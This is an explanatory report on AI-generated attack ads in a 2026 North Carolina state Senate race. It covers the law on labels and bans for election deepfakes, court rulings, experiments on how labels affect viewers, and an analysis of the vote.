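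Lee's ad and Balkcom's both used AI to put an opponent in an invented scene, but viewers needed a label much more for Balkcom's. Bichler could not really have tied herself in a knot, but Ager could have danced in a barn. Balkcom's ad also mixed Ager's real commercial with invented footage, which made it harder to see where the real part ended. A label would at least have made clear that the dance was not a recording of the festival, though not what happened there in 2019.

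Senate Bill 88, as written, would have required a label on the Balkcom ad if it ran on television, and House Bill 1072 would have required one wherever it ran. Representative Eric Ager, Jamie Ager's brother, was one of the House bill's sponsors. But the 11th District race was federal, so a North Carolina law might have had the same problem as Michigan's. A state law has to be clear about federal candidates and the national committees that pay for their ads, or it will fail to cover some of the most expensive advertising in the state.

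### Compelled speech

John Coleman, the lawyer at FIRE, told WHQR that even a disclosure law violates the First Amendment, because it compels speech. The amendment also protects the right not to speak, so the government generally can't make people deliver its message. On this view, if Lee may lawfully show voters a picture of Bichler tied in a knot, the state can't make him add a disclosure to it.

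But campaigns already have to include sentences like this in their ads. North Carolina requires television ads to show on screen who paid for them, and the US Supreme Court has approved similar federal rules. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court let corporations spend freely on elections, but it also voted 8–1 to uphold disclaimers on ads for a hostile documentary about Hillary Clinton. Those disclaimers had to stay on screen for at least four seconds, as Michigan's AI label does. The Court reasoned that a disclaimer may burden speech but does not stop anyone from speaking, and that it helps voters know who is trying to persuade them.

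Courts judge such disclosure rules by a test called exacting scrutiny. The government must show that the disclosure is substantially related to a sufficiently important interest, and since 2021 the Supreme Court has also required the rule to be narrowly tailored. A rule requiring an AI label on a realistic fake should have a reasonable chance of passing this test, because voters have an obvious interest in knowing that the event shown did not happen.

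The comparison with "paid for by" notices is imperfect because those notices identify the speaker, while an AI label describes how the speaker made the message. States do not make campaigns disclose that they retouched a photograph or hired an actor. An AI label can also sound like an accusation, especially when the required wording is "has been manipulated", and it sometimes ruins a joke, which a sponsor's name rarely does.

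A Maryland case shows that it also matters whom a disclosure law regulates. After Russian interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required large online platforms, including newspaper websites, to publish details of the political ads they carried and to keep records for state inspectors. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland and North Carolina, ruled for the newspapers that sued, holding that the law probably violated the First Amendment even under exacting scrutiny.

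The court's main concern was that Maryland had put the burden on platforms, which did not care who won, rather than on the people buying the ads. Candidates will put up with some paperwork to reach voters, but a newspaper that earns little from political ads may stop running them, which reduces political speech. The judges also thought the law was poorly suited to its purpose, because Russian operatives had relied much more on unpaid posts than on paid ads.

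*McManus* is therefore a serious obstacle to any North Carolina law that makes television stations or websites find and label AI ads, but much less of one to a law that requires Lee's committee to label its own. Senate Bill 88 put the duty on the ad's sponsor, which was the safer choice. The decision doesn't settle whether a state can require an AI label, because the Maryland law required disclosure of who bought an ad.

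The most relevant rulings on AI labels come from Christopher Kohls's lawsuit against California's deepfake law, which allowed parody if its maker labelled it as manipulated. When Judge John Mendez first blocked most of the law, he found that forcing a parodist to add the label was compelled speech that diluted the joke. He also objected to the label's size, since its text had to be as large as the largest other text in the video and would have filled the screen in Kohls's case. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* notes that the judge thought the law likely restricted too much protected expression, including satire.

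Some disclosure laws could survive despite Kohls's victory. He did not challenge California's separate rule that political committees must label AI ads, and Michigan's four-second notice is far less intrusive than one that fills the screen. Michigan's other notice, which must run for the whole video, looks more vulnerable. The Hawaii law that a court struck down, which Axios compared to California's, was also a ban that did not apply to content with a disclaimer, so that case did not test a labelling requirement alone either.

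Coleman told WHQR that many bills go after "you, me, and Grandma" for sharing political content online. This objection is stronger against some laws than others. House Bill 1072 extended to social media, but a rule for paid ads and their sponsors, like Michigan's, doesn't apply to ordinary people who share political content. Such a rule also misses deceptive videos that a campaign posts without paying to promote them.

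### What labels do to viewers

Lawmakers usually assume that a label will stop people from believing a fake. Experiments suggest that it helps, but less than one might hope.

*Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans in total. Participants saw social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. The researchers tested labels that explained how the image was made and labels that warned it could mislead. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim, but labels that only identified the image as AI-generated had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post, for example by sharing it.

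Lee's disclaimer was of this weaker type. It told viewers that AI had made the clips, but not that Bichler never did what they showed. Viewers hardly needed to be told that about the pose. In Balkcom's ad, a notice that the dance never took place would probably have been more useful than one that only mentioned AI.

Labels can also reduce belief in things that are true. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested news headlines on almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated a headline as less accurate when it had an AI label, even if it was true or a human had written it. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. Laws like House Bill 1072 require the same notice for any use of AI, so a campaign that used AI to tidy up the background of an honest ad would have to add a label that could make viewers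 doubt it.

*The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with between 175 and 275 participants each, in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some had first received a warning that the video was fake. The warning reduced the video's influence but did not remove it. Many participants still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including some who said they had believed the warning.

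Those participants knew almost nothing else about the person they were judging, and many voters are in the same position with a candidate for state senate. The result is most worrying for ads like Balkcom's, where the fake scene supports an accusation. The pose in Lee's ad wasn't used to accuse Bichler of anything, so viewers had no false claim to remember. They might still have remembered her as faintly ridiculous, which was the point of the ad, and Lee's disclaimer was not meant to prevent that.

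A label also doesn't necessarily make an argument less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect. The messages were text and did not attack an opponent. But if campaign ads work similarly, viewers who noticed Lee's disclaimer could have found his narrator's claims about "socialists" just as persuasive as they would have without it.

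A label may hurt the candidate who uses it. Researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested this in *Artificial Intelligence Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates* (2024). They showed about 1,000 people ads for fictional candidates, some with disclaimers based on the Michigan and Florida laws. Viewers thought less of a candidate whose ad had a disclaimer. In attack ads, the disclaimer hurt the attacker and did not help the target.

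This result dates from a time when voters had seen far fewer AI ads, and people may judge a fictional candidate more harshly for using AI than one they already support. If the effect has lasted, it helps explain why so few campaigns label their ads voluntarily. It also gives some support to Coleman's objection, because a notice that loses the speaker votes is a heavier burden than a neutral statement of fact. A supporter of labels could argue that voters are entitled to dislike AI ads, and that "paid for by" notices can also lose votes if the sponsor is unpopular.

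Lee's joke might have reduced this penalty by presenting the AI as harmless fun. The New York University researchers tested official wording, which sounds much more like an admission of wrongdoing.

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people became more likely to believe the false headlines without one. AI disclaimers could have the same effect on ads that lack them. A North Carolina voter who had seen Lee's notice in August might have come to expect one on any AI ad, and then taken Balkcom's barn dance for real footage because it had none.

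## Banning election deepfakes

A disclosure law would have let Lee's ad run with a notice, which is roughly what happened. A prohibition could have forced it off the air or exposed Lee to prosecution. North Carolina had neither kind of law in 2026. Bitzer counted the state among 19 with no rules on AI in political content.

Bitzer reports that 85% of Americans surveyed by Catawba College and YouGov in September 2026 favoured outlawing the distribution of AI content that falsely shows candidates or election officials saying or doing things they didn't. Read literally, that rule would cover Lee's ad, since Bichler never struck the pose. But legislators usually add conditions about deception and satire to such bans, and those conditions could easily determine whether a ban covers a slapstick ad with a disclaimer.

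### House Bill 934

The North Carolina bill that WHQR discussed is House Bill 934, the AI Regulatory Reform Act, which would make it a crime to create or distribute certain deepfakes. WFAE's *NC House could regulate AI, including making 'deepfakes' a crime* (2025) described the lawmakers behind it as bipartisan. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists two Republicans and two Democrats as the bill's primary sponsors.

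The sponsors filed the bill on 10 April 2025, according to the bill history in the UNC School of Government's *AI Regulatory Reform Act* (2025). On 6 May 2025, a judiciary committee approved a rewritten version and sent it to the House's election law committee. The history lists no later action, so the bill had been idle for almost 16 months when Lee's ad came out. WHQR reported that legislators had filed the bill "earlier this year" and that it had been in the election law committee since May, but both events happened in 2025.

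WHQR thought the bill would probably cover the ad. It quoted the part of the definition about depicting "a natural person speaking or acting" in ways that person did not, which the ad plainly does. But the rewritten text, in the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Regulatory Reform Act* (2025), includes several other conditions.

| Condition in the bill | Does Lee's ad meet it? |
|---|---|
| The video shows a real person doing something she did not do | Yes |
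| Someone generated or altered it digitally | Yes, as the disclaimer admits |
| Its maker intended to deceive | Probably not |
| A reasonable person would not know that the depiction is false | Not for the pose; possibly for the opening stretches if shown without the disclaimer |
| It is not satire, parody, commentary or criticism of "artistic or newsworthy value" | Probably not |
| The person shown did not consent | Yes |
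| The maker or distributor acted knowingly, in order to harm someone, injure a candidate or influence an election | Yes |

The last condition is easy to prove against any attack ad, because attack ads are meant to injure a candidate's chances. Intent to deceive is much harder to prove, for the same reasons as under Texas's definition. The bill doesn't specify what the deception has to be about, so a prosecutor might argue that the video was meant to deceive voters about who supported Bichler. But the prosecutor would still have to show that a reasonable person could not tell that the depiction was false, and the claim about the AFSC came from the narrator, not from anything the figure did.

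The exclusion for satire would probably protect the ad even if the other conditions were met. It might also protect much worse ads. It mentions "criticism" as well as satire, so the sponsor of almost any attack ad could try to use it. The National Republican Congressional Committee, for example, could have described Jennifer Balkcom's invented barn dance as criticism of Jamie Ager's record. A court could reject that argument by holding that a deceptive fake has no artistic or newsworthy value, but the bill gives judges little guidance on what those words mean.

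WHQR's reading is therefore probably wrong for the current text. It is somewhat closer to the first edition, which the North Carolina General Assembly published in April 2025, because that version had no reasonable-person test and no exclusion for satire. But the first edition required intent to deceive, so Lee would still have had a good defence.

Breaking the law would be a Class 1 misdemeanor, the same as leaving out the AI label under the failed Senate Bill 88. The person depicted could also sue for at least $10,000, or $1,000 for each time someone redistributed the deepfake if that was more, plus punitive damages and legal fees. Christopher Kohls's 2024 AI video of Kamala Harris, for example, was reposted more than 240,000 times, which would come to more than $240 million. Kohls would have had a defence because he labelled his video as parody, but a campaign that posted an unlabelled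 fake might not.

The bill is not limited to a set period before an election. It also does not automatically protect labelled videos, although a clear label is good evidence that the maker did not intend to deceive. According to McCraw's (2025) legislative staff analysis, *House Bill 934*, the rewritten version exempts internet services and the developers of AI tools. The company whose video generator Lee's committee used would therefore not have been liable. Television stations are not exempt, but a station that merely sells airtime does not usually intend to injure a candidate.

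### Broader North Carolina proposals

Other North Carolina bills would have been more likely to cover Lee's ad because they did not require a deepfake to be deceptive. In 2024, Democrats proposed Senate Bill 880, which would have banned deepfakes in the 90 days before an election. The bill defined deepfakes as synthetic images, audio or video generated to injure the reputation of a candidate or party, according to WRAL's *Democrats aim to ban 'deepfake' images in North Carolina*. Lee's ad was circulating 72 days before the 2026 election and was clearly meant to make Bichler look bad.

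House Bill 1161, from May 2026, goes further still. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Omnibus Artificial Intelligence Protections* (2026) would bar candidates, parties, political committees and other sponsors from using AI in any political ad, even to write it. Lee's disclaimer would not have exempted his ad. The bill protects clearly labelled AI content only for people who have no connection to a campaign or political action committee.

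Under the bill, a convicted sponsor would pay a fine of ten times what it cost to make and distribute the ad. A candidate's committee could not ask for donations for two years, and the state would freeze a political action committee's bank account. Because the bill defines AI as any computer system that imitates intelligent human behaviour, it could cover a campaign that used a chatbot to correct the grammar in an email to voters. The ban is one part of a long bill that also covers schools and hiring. Representative Hawkins, one of the bill's four primary sponsors, also sponsored House Bill 934.

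North Carolina already restricts some AI-made pictures of real people. McCraw notes that in 2024 the legislature extended its laws on private sexual images and sexual extortion to realistic AI fakes. Bichler might have been able to use those laws if Lee's committee had shown her in a sexual scene rather than a yoga class.

### The bans in Minnesota, Texas and Maryland

WHQR, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, named Minnesota, Texas and Maryland as the three states that prohibit some election deepfakes. Lee's ad would probably have been legal in all three, mostly because it was an obvious joke.

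Minnesota's law applies to anyone who spreads a deepfake knowingly or with reckless disregard for whether it is one. It applies only if the person depicted did not consent and the distributor intended to injure a candidate or influence an election. The original 2023 law covered the 90 days before an election. A 2024 amendment covers the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the period after absentee voting begins. Lee's ad came out within the original 90-day period. If it was still running when absentee voting began, it would also have fallen within the period covered by the amendment.

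The ad would probably have fallen outside the law's definition of a deepfake, which requires a depiction realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. If a court had disagreed, Lee could have faced worse than a fine. Under the 2024 amendment, a state or local candidate who breaks the law must forfeit their nomination or office and can't be appointed to another one. A candidate could therefore lose a seat that an ad had helped them win, which would also deprive voters of the person they elected.

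Texas bans deepfake videos only in the 30 days before an election. Lee's ad appeared well before that period, and even if it was still running in October, a prosecutor would have had to prove intent to deceive. The Texas law covers only videos, so it would have allowed the mailers that confused Bichler at any time.

Maryland's ban has no time limit, according to WHQR, so a campaign there can't avoid it by releasing a fake in the summer. If the final law kept the February version's exemption for satire and parody, Lee could have relied on it.

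Any of these states' bans would be more likely to apply to a believable, unlabelled video such as Balkcom's. Her ad appeared in October, within the periods covered by the Minnesota and Texas bans, and it showed something Ager could physically have done. A state may still be unable to enforce its ban in a congressional race, as Michigan found with its disclosure law.

### The dispute over bans

The main argument for bans is that a deepfake can appear too late to debunk. Public Citizen warns that someone could release one hours or days before an election. A defamation suit can't repair that damage, because a court might award the losing candidate money years later but would not normally restore the lost votes. Labels help less than their supporters hope, since a video can influence people even after they are warned that it is fake. On this view, the state has to stop the most deceptive videos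 before voters see them.

Police and prosecutors may also act only after the election, when the fake has already had its effect on voters. The ban then helps only by deterring other people. It might deter a candidate's committee, which has a name, a bank account and a reputation, but it is less likely to deter an anonymous account or someone abroad.

Bichler had about ten weeks to answer Lee's ad, and she did so in the press and at a public forum. WHQR also had time to check the claims about her supporters. Voters who saw the Balkcom ad in the second half of October had much less time to find out what had really happened at the 2019 festival.

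John Coleman, a lawyer at FIRE, told WHQR he thinks many bans are too broad and cover parody, memes and ordinary commentary. He also objects that they often apply to people who share political content online as well as to candidates. Finally, he worries that a ban lets a candidate or official go to court and get an ad taken down during the campaign.

He is right that House Bill 1161 is too broad, since it would ban even a truthful ad if a chatbot had written the script. His complaint is weaker against House Bill 934, which excludes satire and uses a reasonable-person test. His point about ordinary users still applies to that bill, since anyone who knowingly reposted a deepfake to influence an election could face a criminal charge. A legislature could limit the offence to campaigns and paid advertisers, but that would leave the same gap for unpaid posts that disclosure laws have.

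The objection about rushed court orders is the most serious. A judge might have a few days to decide whether a reasonable voter would believe a video, whether it counts as satire and what its maker intended. Wrongly leaving a fake up may deceive voters, while wrongly taking down a lawful ad stops the candidate from showing it in the only weeks when it could affect the vote. Neither mistake can be undone after the election. Supporters of bans tend to emphasise the risk of deceiving voters, while Coleman emphasises the risk of blocking lawful ads.

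He prefers to let candidates and voters answer false speech with more speech. WHQR's Benjamin Schachtman wasn't fully convinced by FIRE's position. He came close to agreeing with it on bans but still supported disclosure laws. Answering with more speech worked reasonably well in Lee's case, but it would work less well against a convincing fake that appeared the night before an election.

### Strict scrutiny and the Hawaii ruling

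Judges usually test bans on political deepfakes under strict scrutiny, which is tougher than the exacting scrutiny they apply to disclosure rules for campaign ads. Strict scrutiny applies when a law restricts speech because of its content. A deepfake ban does this, since an official has to look at what a video shows to decide whether it is legal.

To pass the test, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts no more speech than necessary. Courts take the state's interest in protecting elections seriously. Narrow tailoring is harder to show, because the law fails if the state could achieve its aim while restricting less speech.

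A state can avoid strict scrutiny if it punishes only speech in the traditional categories that the First Amendment doesn't protect, such as fraud and defamation. Lies in general are not one of these categories. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to falsely claim to have won the Medal of Honor. A state therefore can't ban a deepfake of a candidate simply because it is false.

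Hawaii's law shows how hard the test is to pass. Act 191, signed in July 2024, prohibited people from recklessly distributing "materially deceptive media" that risked harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects or changing how people voted. It applied to ads that would make a reasonable viewer believe a person had done something they had not. The ban ran for almost the whole campaign, from early February of each election year until the general election in November. People could avoid liability by including a disclaimer, but in a video it had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text.

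The Babylon Bee, a conservative Christian satire site, and a Hawaii voter sued over Hawaii's Act 191 in June 2025. Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for them on 30 January 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reproduces much of her reasoning. She held that Act 191 went beyond defamation and fraud because those usually involve actual harm, while the act required only a risk of it.

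The state then had to show that less restrictive measures would not work. Park considered several, including government fact-checking, teaching voters to recognise deepfakes, and enforcing Hawaii's existing laws. The state's expert argued that deepfakes are realistic and memorable and spread too fast for corrections to catch up. The plaintiffs' expert replied that the same is true of written misinformation. Barari and colleagues found something similar when they compared fake videos with text. Park thought targeted counter-speech appeared viable.

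The two experts largely agreed that voter education would help. The state's expert objected mainly that it would take more resources than a ban, and Park answered with a Supreme Court principle that a state can't "sacrifice speech for efficiency". The state also offered no evidence that its existing laws were inadequate, even though it had conceded that much of what Act 191 covered was already defamation.

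Her reasoning is less persuasive for a fake released on the eve of an election. A school course on media literacy won't help a voter who sees the video that night, and a government fact-check may not reach them in time. But Hawaii's law applied for about nine months, including long periods when a candidate could easily reply. A ban covering only the last few days would fit the argument about timing much better, although no court has said that one would survive a legal challenge.

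Park also found the law too vague. A person sharing a video had to guess whether it might damage a candidate, and officials had to make the same guess when deciding whom to charge. That gave officials room to punish views they disliked. Most campaign ads are meant to damage someone's prospects, so the risk standard would have excluded very little.

Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, called the decision an important victory for satirists. Hawaii chose not to appeal, making the decision final, and agreed in May 2026 to pay more than $118,000 in legal fees, according to *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Challenging Anti-Free Speech Law in Hawaii* (2025) by Alliance Defending Freedom, the conservative legal group that represented the site. The ruling does not bind courts in North Carolina, but anyone challenging a ban there could use its arguments.

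### The California and Minnesota cases

California passed two laws on election deepfakes in 2024, and Judge John Mendez ruled against both in August 2025. One would have required large social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates close to an election if users reported them. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that the challengers included Elon Musk's company X Corp., which owns the social network X. Mendez held that this law conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post.

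The other law, at issue in *Kohls v. Bonta*, restricted people who distributed deceptive election content. Mendez had blocked most of it in October 2024, and his final ruling rested on the First Amendment. In July 2026, a guest on MPR News (2026) still described much of the law as blocked. The guest was discussing a Minnesota law on AI-generated intimate images, and thought it would be easier to defend because California's law had restricted protected political speech. For the same reason, North Carolina's 2024 law on sexual images is easier to defend than a ban on campaign ads would be.

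Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes is still in force, but no court has decided whether it is constitutional. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator who had voted for the ban, sued in September 2024. To have standing, each needed to have suffered an injury or face a real threat of one. Judge Laura Provinzino found that Kohls had no standing because the law did not cover his labelled parodies. Franson did have standing, having reshared the Harris video without a label, but the judge refused to block the law for her because Franson had waited more than 16 months after it passed to sue.

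The Eighth Circuit agreed on 9 February 2026. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) said the court was ruling only on the delay. The plaintiffs' lawyers had wanted guidance on the constitutional question, but he replied that the court gives only the guidance needed to decide a case. The ruling therefore does not show that Minnesota's ban can pass strict scrutiny.

The ruling offers some protection to people who label their parodies, but the plaintiffs did not think they could safely rely on it. In a petition for a rehearing, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), which represents them, objected that Kohls's parody label was in the video's title, not in the video itself. A title can disappear when someone copies the clip. Lee's disclaimer was inside his ad, so it would usually stay with the footage unless someone cut it out.

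The court denied a rehearing, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page since updated. The page also reports that Minnesota's attorney general submitted an expert declaration that free speech alone could not counteract deepfakes, and that the declaration cited a journal article that did not exist. The expert, Jeff Hancock, had used ChatGPT, which invented the reference. Provinzino excluded the whole declaration, so the state lost some of the evidence it would need to show that a ban was necessary.

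X Corp. brought its own challenge in 2025. That July, the court paused the company's constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal was over but let its Section 230 claim continue (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). By early December, Provinzino had refused to rule for X because the company had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025). According to FindLaw, she thought X was unlikely to spread deepfakes recklessly or try to influence an election with them. After the Eighth Circuit's decision, the Kohls case was on hold so that the court could consider coordinating it with X's.

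These rulings suggest that courts are likely to strike down bans on election deepfakes, but they don't settle the question. Judges in California and Hawaii ruled the bans there unconstitutional, while courts have so far avoided the constitutional question in Minnesota. No federal appeals court has yet said whether a narrow ban on realistic, unlabelled fakes could be constitutional.

### *Grimmett v. Freeman*

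The federal appeals court that covers North Carolina has given the state a more direct warning. A state law dating from at least 1931 made it a misdemeanor to spread a "derogatory" report about a candidate to hurt their chances, knowing it was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was true. The law's purpose was similar to that of a deepfake ban.

In 2020 Josh Stein, then the state's attorney general and now its governor, ran for re-election against Jim O'Neill, a district attorney. Stein's campaign ran an ad accusing O'Neill of leaving 1,500 rape kits untested on a shelf. O'Neill complained to the State Board of Elections, arguing that the police were responsible for testing the kits. The office of Wake County's district attorney, Lorrin Freeman, investigated and moved towards criminal charges. Stein's campaign, the company that produced the ad, and Juliet Grimmett, who had appeared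 in it, sued to stop the prosecution.

In February 2023 the Fourth Circuit ruled that the law probably violated the First Amendment because prosecutors could use it against a true statement if the speaker had been reckless about whether it was true. The court added that the law would probably still violate the First Amendment if it covered only lies, because it banned lies about candidates but not about celebrities or private citizens. The judges were suspicious because legislators had restricted the kind of speech most likely to threaten their own careers.

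This reasoning would be a serious problem for Senate Bill 880, which, as WRAL described it, covered AI content meant to injure the reputation of a candidate or party, even if nothing in it was false. House Bill 1161 would ban even a truthful, flattering ad if its sponsor used AI, so it would be very hard to defend as narrowly tailored.

House Bill 934 would be easier to defend than the old law. It requires a false depiction, and it protects not only candidates but also private people, from deepfakes meant to harass or harm them. Its sponsors could argue that it is not a special rule for politicians. But the bill also has a separate clause about injuring candidates and influencing elections, which a court might treat much as it treated the old law. Even if the legislature had passed the bill in 2025, Lee could have challenged it on this ground before a jury considered his yoga joke.

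### Which ads television stations can refuse

A television station has its own First Amendment rights and can usually decline an ad it dislikes, but candidates' ads are an exception. Under Section 315 of the federal Communications Act of 1934, a station that lets a legally qualified candidate "use" its airtime may not censor what the candidate broadcasts. It must also offer opponents an equal opportunity to buy time.

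An ad counts as a "use" if the sponsoring candidate's voice or picture is identifiable in it. A brief appearance in the sponsorship notice can be enough. The station then has to run the ad unaltered, even if it contains a falsehood or an offensive deepfake. Because the station can't censor the ad, the Supreme Court ruled in *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959) that it can't be sued for defamation over it, though the candidate is still liable.

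Lee was a candidate and his committee paid for the ad, so it would have qualified as a use if it included his face or voice. WHQR did not describe any such appearance, but it focused on the yoga scenes and did not describe the whole ad. Bichler's likeness would not have made the ad a use, because an unflattering picture of an opponent does not count as an appearance by that opponent. If Lee did not appear in the ad, the stations were free to refuse it.

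If Lee appeared in the ad, a station could have avoided running it only by refusing to sell airtime to any candidate in the race. Stations must give candidates for federal office reasonable access to airtime, but they have no such duty to candidates for state senate. Once a station had sold time to Lee, it could not reject the deepfake. The same rule may explain why Lee's lawyers failed to get local stations to drop Marcia Morgan's ad in 2022. If Morgan appeared in it, the stations were not allowed to drop it.

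The rule also limits state deepfake bans. North Carolina could try to punish Lee for making an illegal ad, but it could not require a station to reject the ad if federal law required it to run. A court order against Lee's committee would be more practical, though it would raise the First Amendment problems that Coleman described.

Ads from parties and other outside groups have no such protection, and stations can be sued for defamation over them. In 2022 several North Carolina stations, including WSOC in Charlotte, pulled an ad by the National Republican Senatorial Committee against Cheri Beasley, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate. According to WFAE, the ad claimed that as a judge on the state Supreme Court, Beasley had "set free" a child pornography offender. She had actually joined a decision that a detective had illegally searched the man's USB drive, and the man served another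 two years over a separate image.

The committee replaced the line with a claim that Beasley had sided with the offender instead of the police. It soon said the ad was back on every station where it had bought time. The stations got a factual claim changed within days, without a new law or a court order, but the revised ad was about as harsh on Beasley.

Bichler might have done something similar if an outside group had paid for Lee's ad. She could have written to the stations about the claim that the AFSC supported her, and Lee's screenshot would have given them little reason to keep running it. The stations might have asked the group to cut only that line and keep the yoga scene.

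## How voters respond to AI attack ads

Lee lost his seat about ten weeks after his committee released the ad. Some voters may have turned against him because of it, but the result alone can't show that, because Republicans lost ground across North Carolina in 2026, including in districts where nobody had seen the yoga video.

### The result in District 7

Bichler won with 48,535 votes to Lee's 43,718, or 52.6% to 47.4%. Lee had won narrowly in 2022 and comfortably in 2024.

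| Year | Votes for Lee | Votes for the Democrat | Result for Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 44,908 | 43,198 (Marcia Morgan) | Won by 1,710 votes, or 1.9 points |
| 2024 | 63,217 | 52,953 (David Hill) | Won by 10,264 votes, or 8.5 points |
| 2026 | 43,718 | 48,535 (Jessica Bichler) | Lost by 4,817 votes, or 5.2 points |

Legislators redrew the district's boundaries in 2023, so 2024 is the better year to compare with 2026. The comparison is still imperfect because the 2024 race coincided with a presidential election, had almost 29,000 more voters, and included a Libertarian, who took 4% of the vote.

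In 2026, District 7 was "far and away the most expensive race" for the legislature in the Wilmington area (Keith, Reith and Schachtman, *Cape Fear region General Assembly candidates raised roughly $6 million*, 2026). Party committees had also spent heavily on the 2022 race (Port City Daily, *The NC-7 Senate race is breaking campaign spending records*, 2022). Voters in 2026 therefore saw the yoga ad among many others from both sides.

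Both parties also had an unusual reason to care about this seat, since Lee, the majority leader, wanted to replace Phil Berger as leader of the state Senate. Berger, who had held that role since 2005, lost his Republican primary in March by 23 votes. Billman (2026), in *Michael Lee's Two-Front War*, called Lee's seat a swing district that Democrats repeatedly target.

The day after the election, Bichler discussed her Senate District 7 victory, the ad and her priorities for office in an interview with WWAY (Smelser, 2026). No one has published a measurement of how the ad affected votes.

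### Comparing Lee with other Republican senators

Democrats gained four seats in the state Senate in 2026, and their US Senate candidate, Roy Cooper, won North Carolina by almost 20 points. If the yoga ad badly hurt Lee, he should have lost more support than similar Republicans.

Six other incumbent Republican senators make a reasonable comparison. Each had beaten a Democrat by less than 20 points in 2024 and faced a Democrat again in 2026. The table gives the Democratic share of the two-party vote in each district. The changes were calculated before rounding.

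| District | Democratic share, 2024 | Democratic share, 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (Hoke, Robeson and Scotland counties) | 41.3% | 49.8% | +8.5 |
| **7 (most of New Hanover County)** | **45.6%** | **52.6%** | **+7.0** |
| 8 (Brunswick, Columbus and part of New Hanover) | 40.1% | 46.7% | +6.6 |
| 4 (Greene, Wayne and Wilson) | 44.9% | 51.2% | +6.3 |
| 3 (Beaufort, Craven and Lenoir) | 40.0% | 45.1% | +5.1 |
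| 11 (Franklin, Nash and Vance) | 48.7% | 52.7% | +4.0 |
| 2 (eight counties, including Halifax and Carteret) | 42.7% | 46.3% | +3.5 |

The average change in the other six districts was 5.7 points, so District 7 moved 1.4 points further towards the Democrats. That is roughly 1,260 people voting for Bichler instead of Lee. Bichler would still have won if they had all voted for Lee, because he needed about 2,400 of her voters to switch.

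Even that small difference depends on which districts are in the comparison. Raising the cut-off from 20 points to 25 adds Districts 10, 12, 25 and 43, which all moved sharply towards the Democrats. The average change then rises to 7.4 points, which means Lee did slightly better than the typical Republican. Neighbouring District 8, which includes the part of Wilmington left out of Lee's district, moved almost as far as District 7.

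Other Wilmington-area results also suggest that the cause was broader than one ad. *Election 2026* (Schachtman, 2026) reported that Democrats swept the New Hanover County school board and county commissioner races, where the losing Republicans had not run a similar ad.

The ad may have had an effect, but an effect of one or two points in either direction would be impossible to detect because individual districts differ by several points for many reasons. The 1.4 points could reflect a backlash against the ad, but could equally reflect Bichler's campaigning, the money both sides spent, or the mix of voters in a coastal city. Several of the comparison districts are much more rural. The ad might also have won Lee some votes while something else cost him more.

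A better test would have needed planning before the ad came out. Lee's campaign could have shown the ad in some randomly chosen areas and not in others, then polled people in both. The campaign has not reported doing anything like this.

### Three expectations about the ad

People who make attack ads generally expect them to lower voters' opinion of the opponent. Many voters knew little about Bichler, a first-time candidate, so a memorable ad might have shaped their first impression of her. If the ad did lower their opinion of her, Lee lost despite it.

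The AI images may also have made the ad harder to ignore. Someone who had stopped noticing the usual grey photographs and ominous music in attack ads might still watch a yoga teacher twist into a contorted pose. But attention helps Lee only if viewers also think worse of Bichler afterward. They might remember the pose and forget the claims about her supporters, or remember mainly that Lee had made a strange video.

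The third expectation is that the ad will cause a backlash. WHQR suggested that unaffiliated voters might dislike its negativity, and some viewers dislike AI material in general. Bichler encouraged both reactions by calling the ad creepy and dismissing it as slop.

The ad could have affected different voters in each of these ways. A Republican might have laughed and become keener to vote, while an unaffiliated voter leaning towards Lee might have been put off. The ad's overall effect would depend on how many people reacted each way, and research on older attack ads gives some idea of what to expect.

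### Research on negative advertising

*The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007), the best-known review of this research, combined the results of 111 studies. It found that negative campaigning tended to be more memorable than positive campaigning and to increase what people knew about a race, but did not find that it was an effective way to win votes. There was also no reliable evidence that negative campaigning kept people from voting, though it slightly reduced trust in government.

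This fits the second expectation better than the first. An ad can be hard to forget without helping the candidate who paid for it.

Later experiments suggest that most individual ads have very little effect. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on 49 ads, conducted with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. The researchers randomly assigned people to watch campaign ads or an unrelated commercial. On average, a campaign ad changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by less than one percentage point. Attack ads did not work noticeably better than positive ones.

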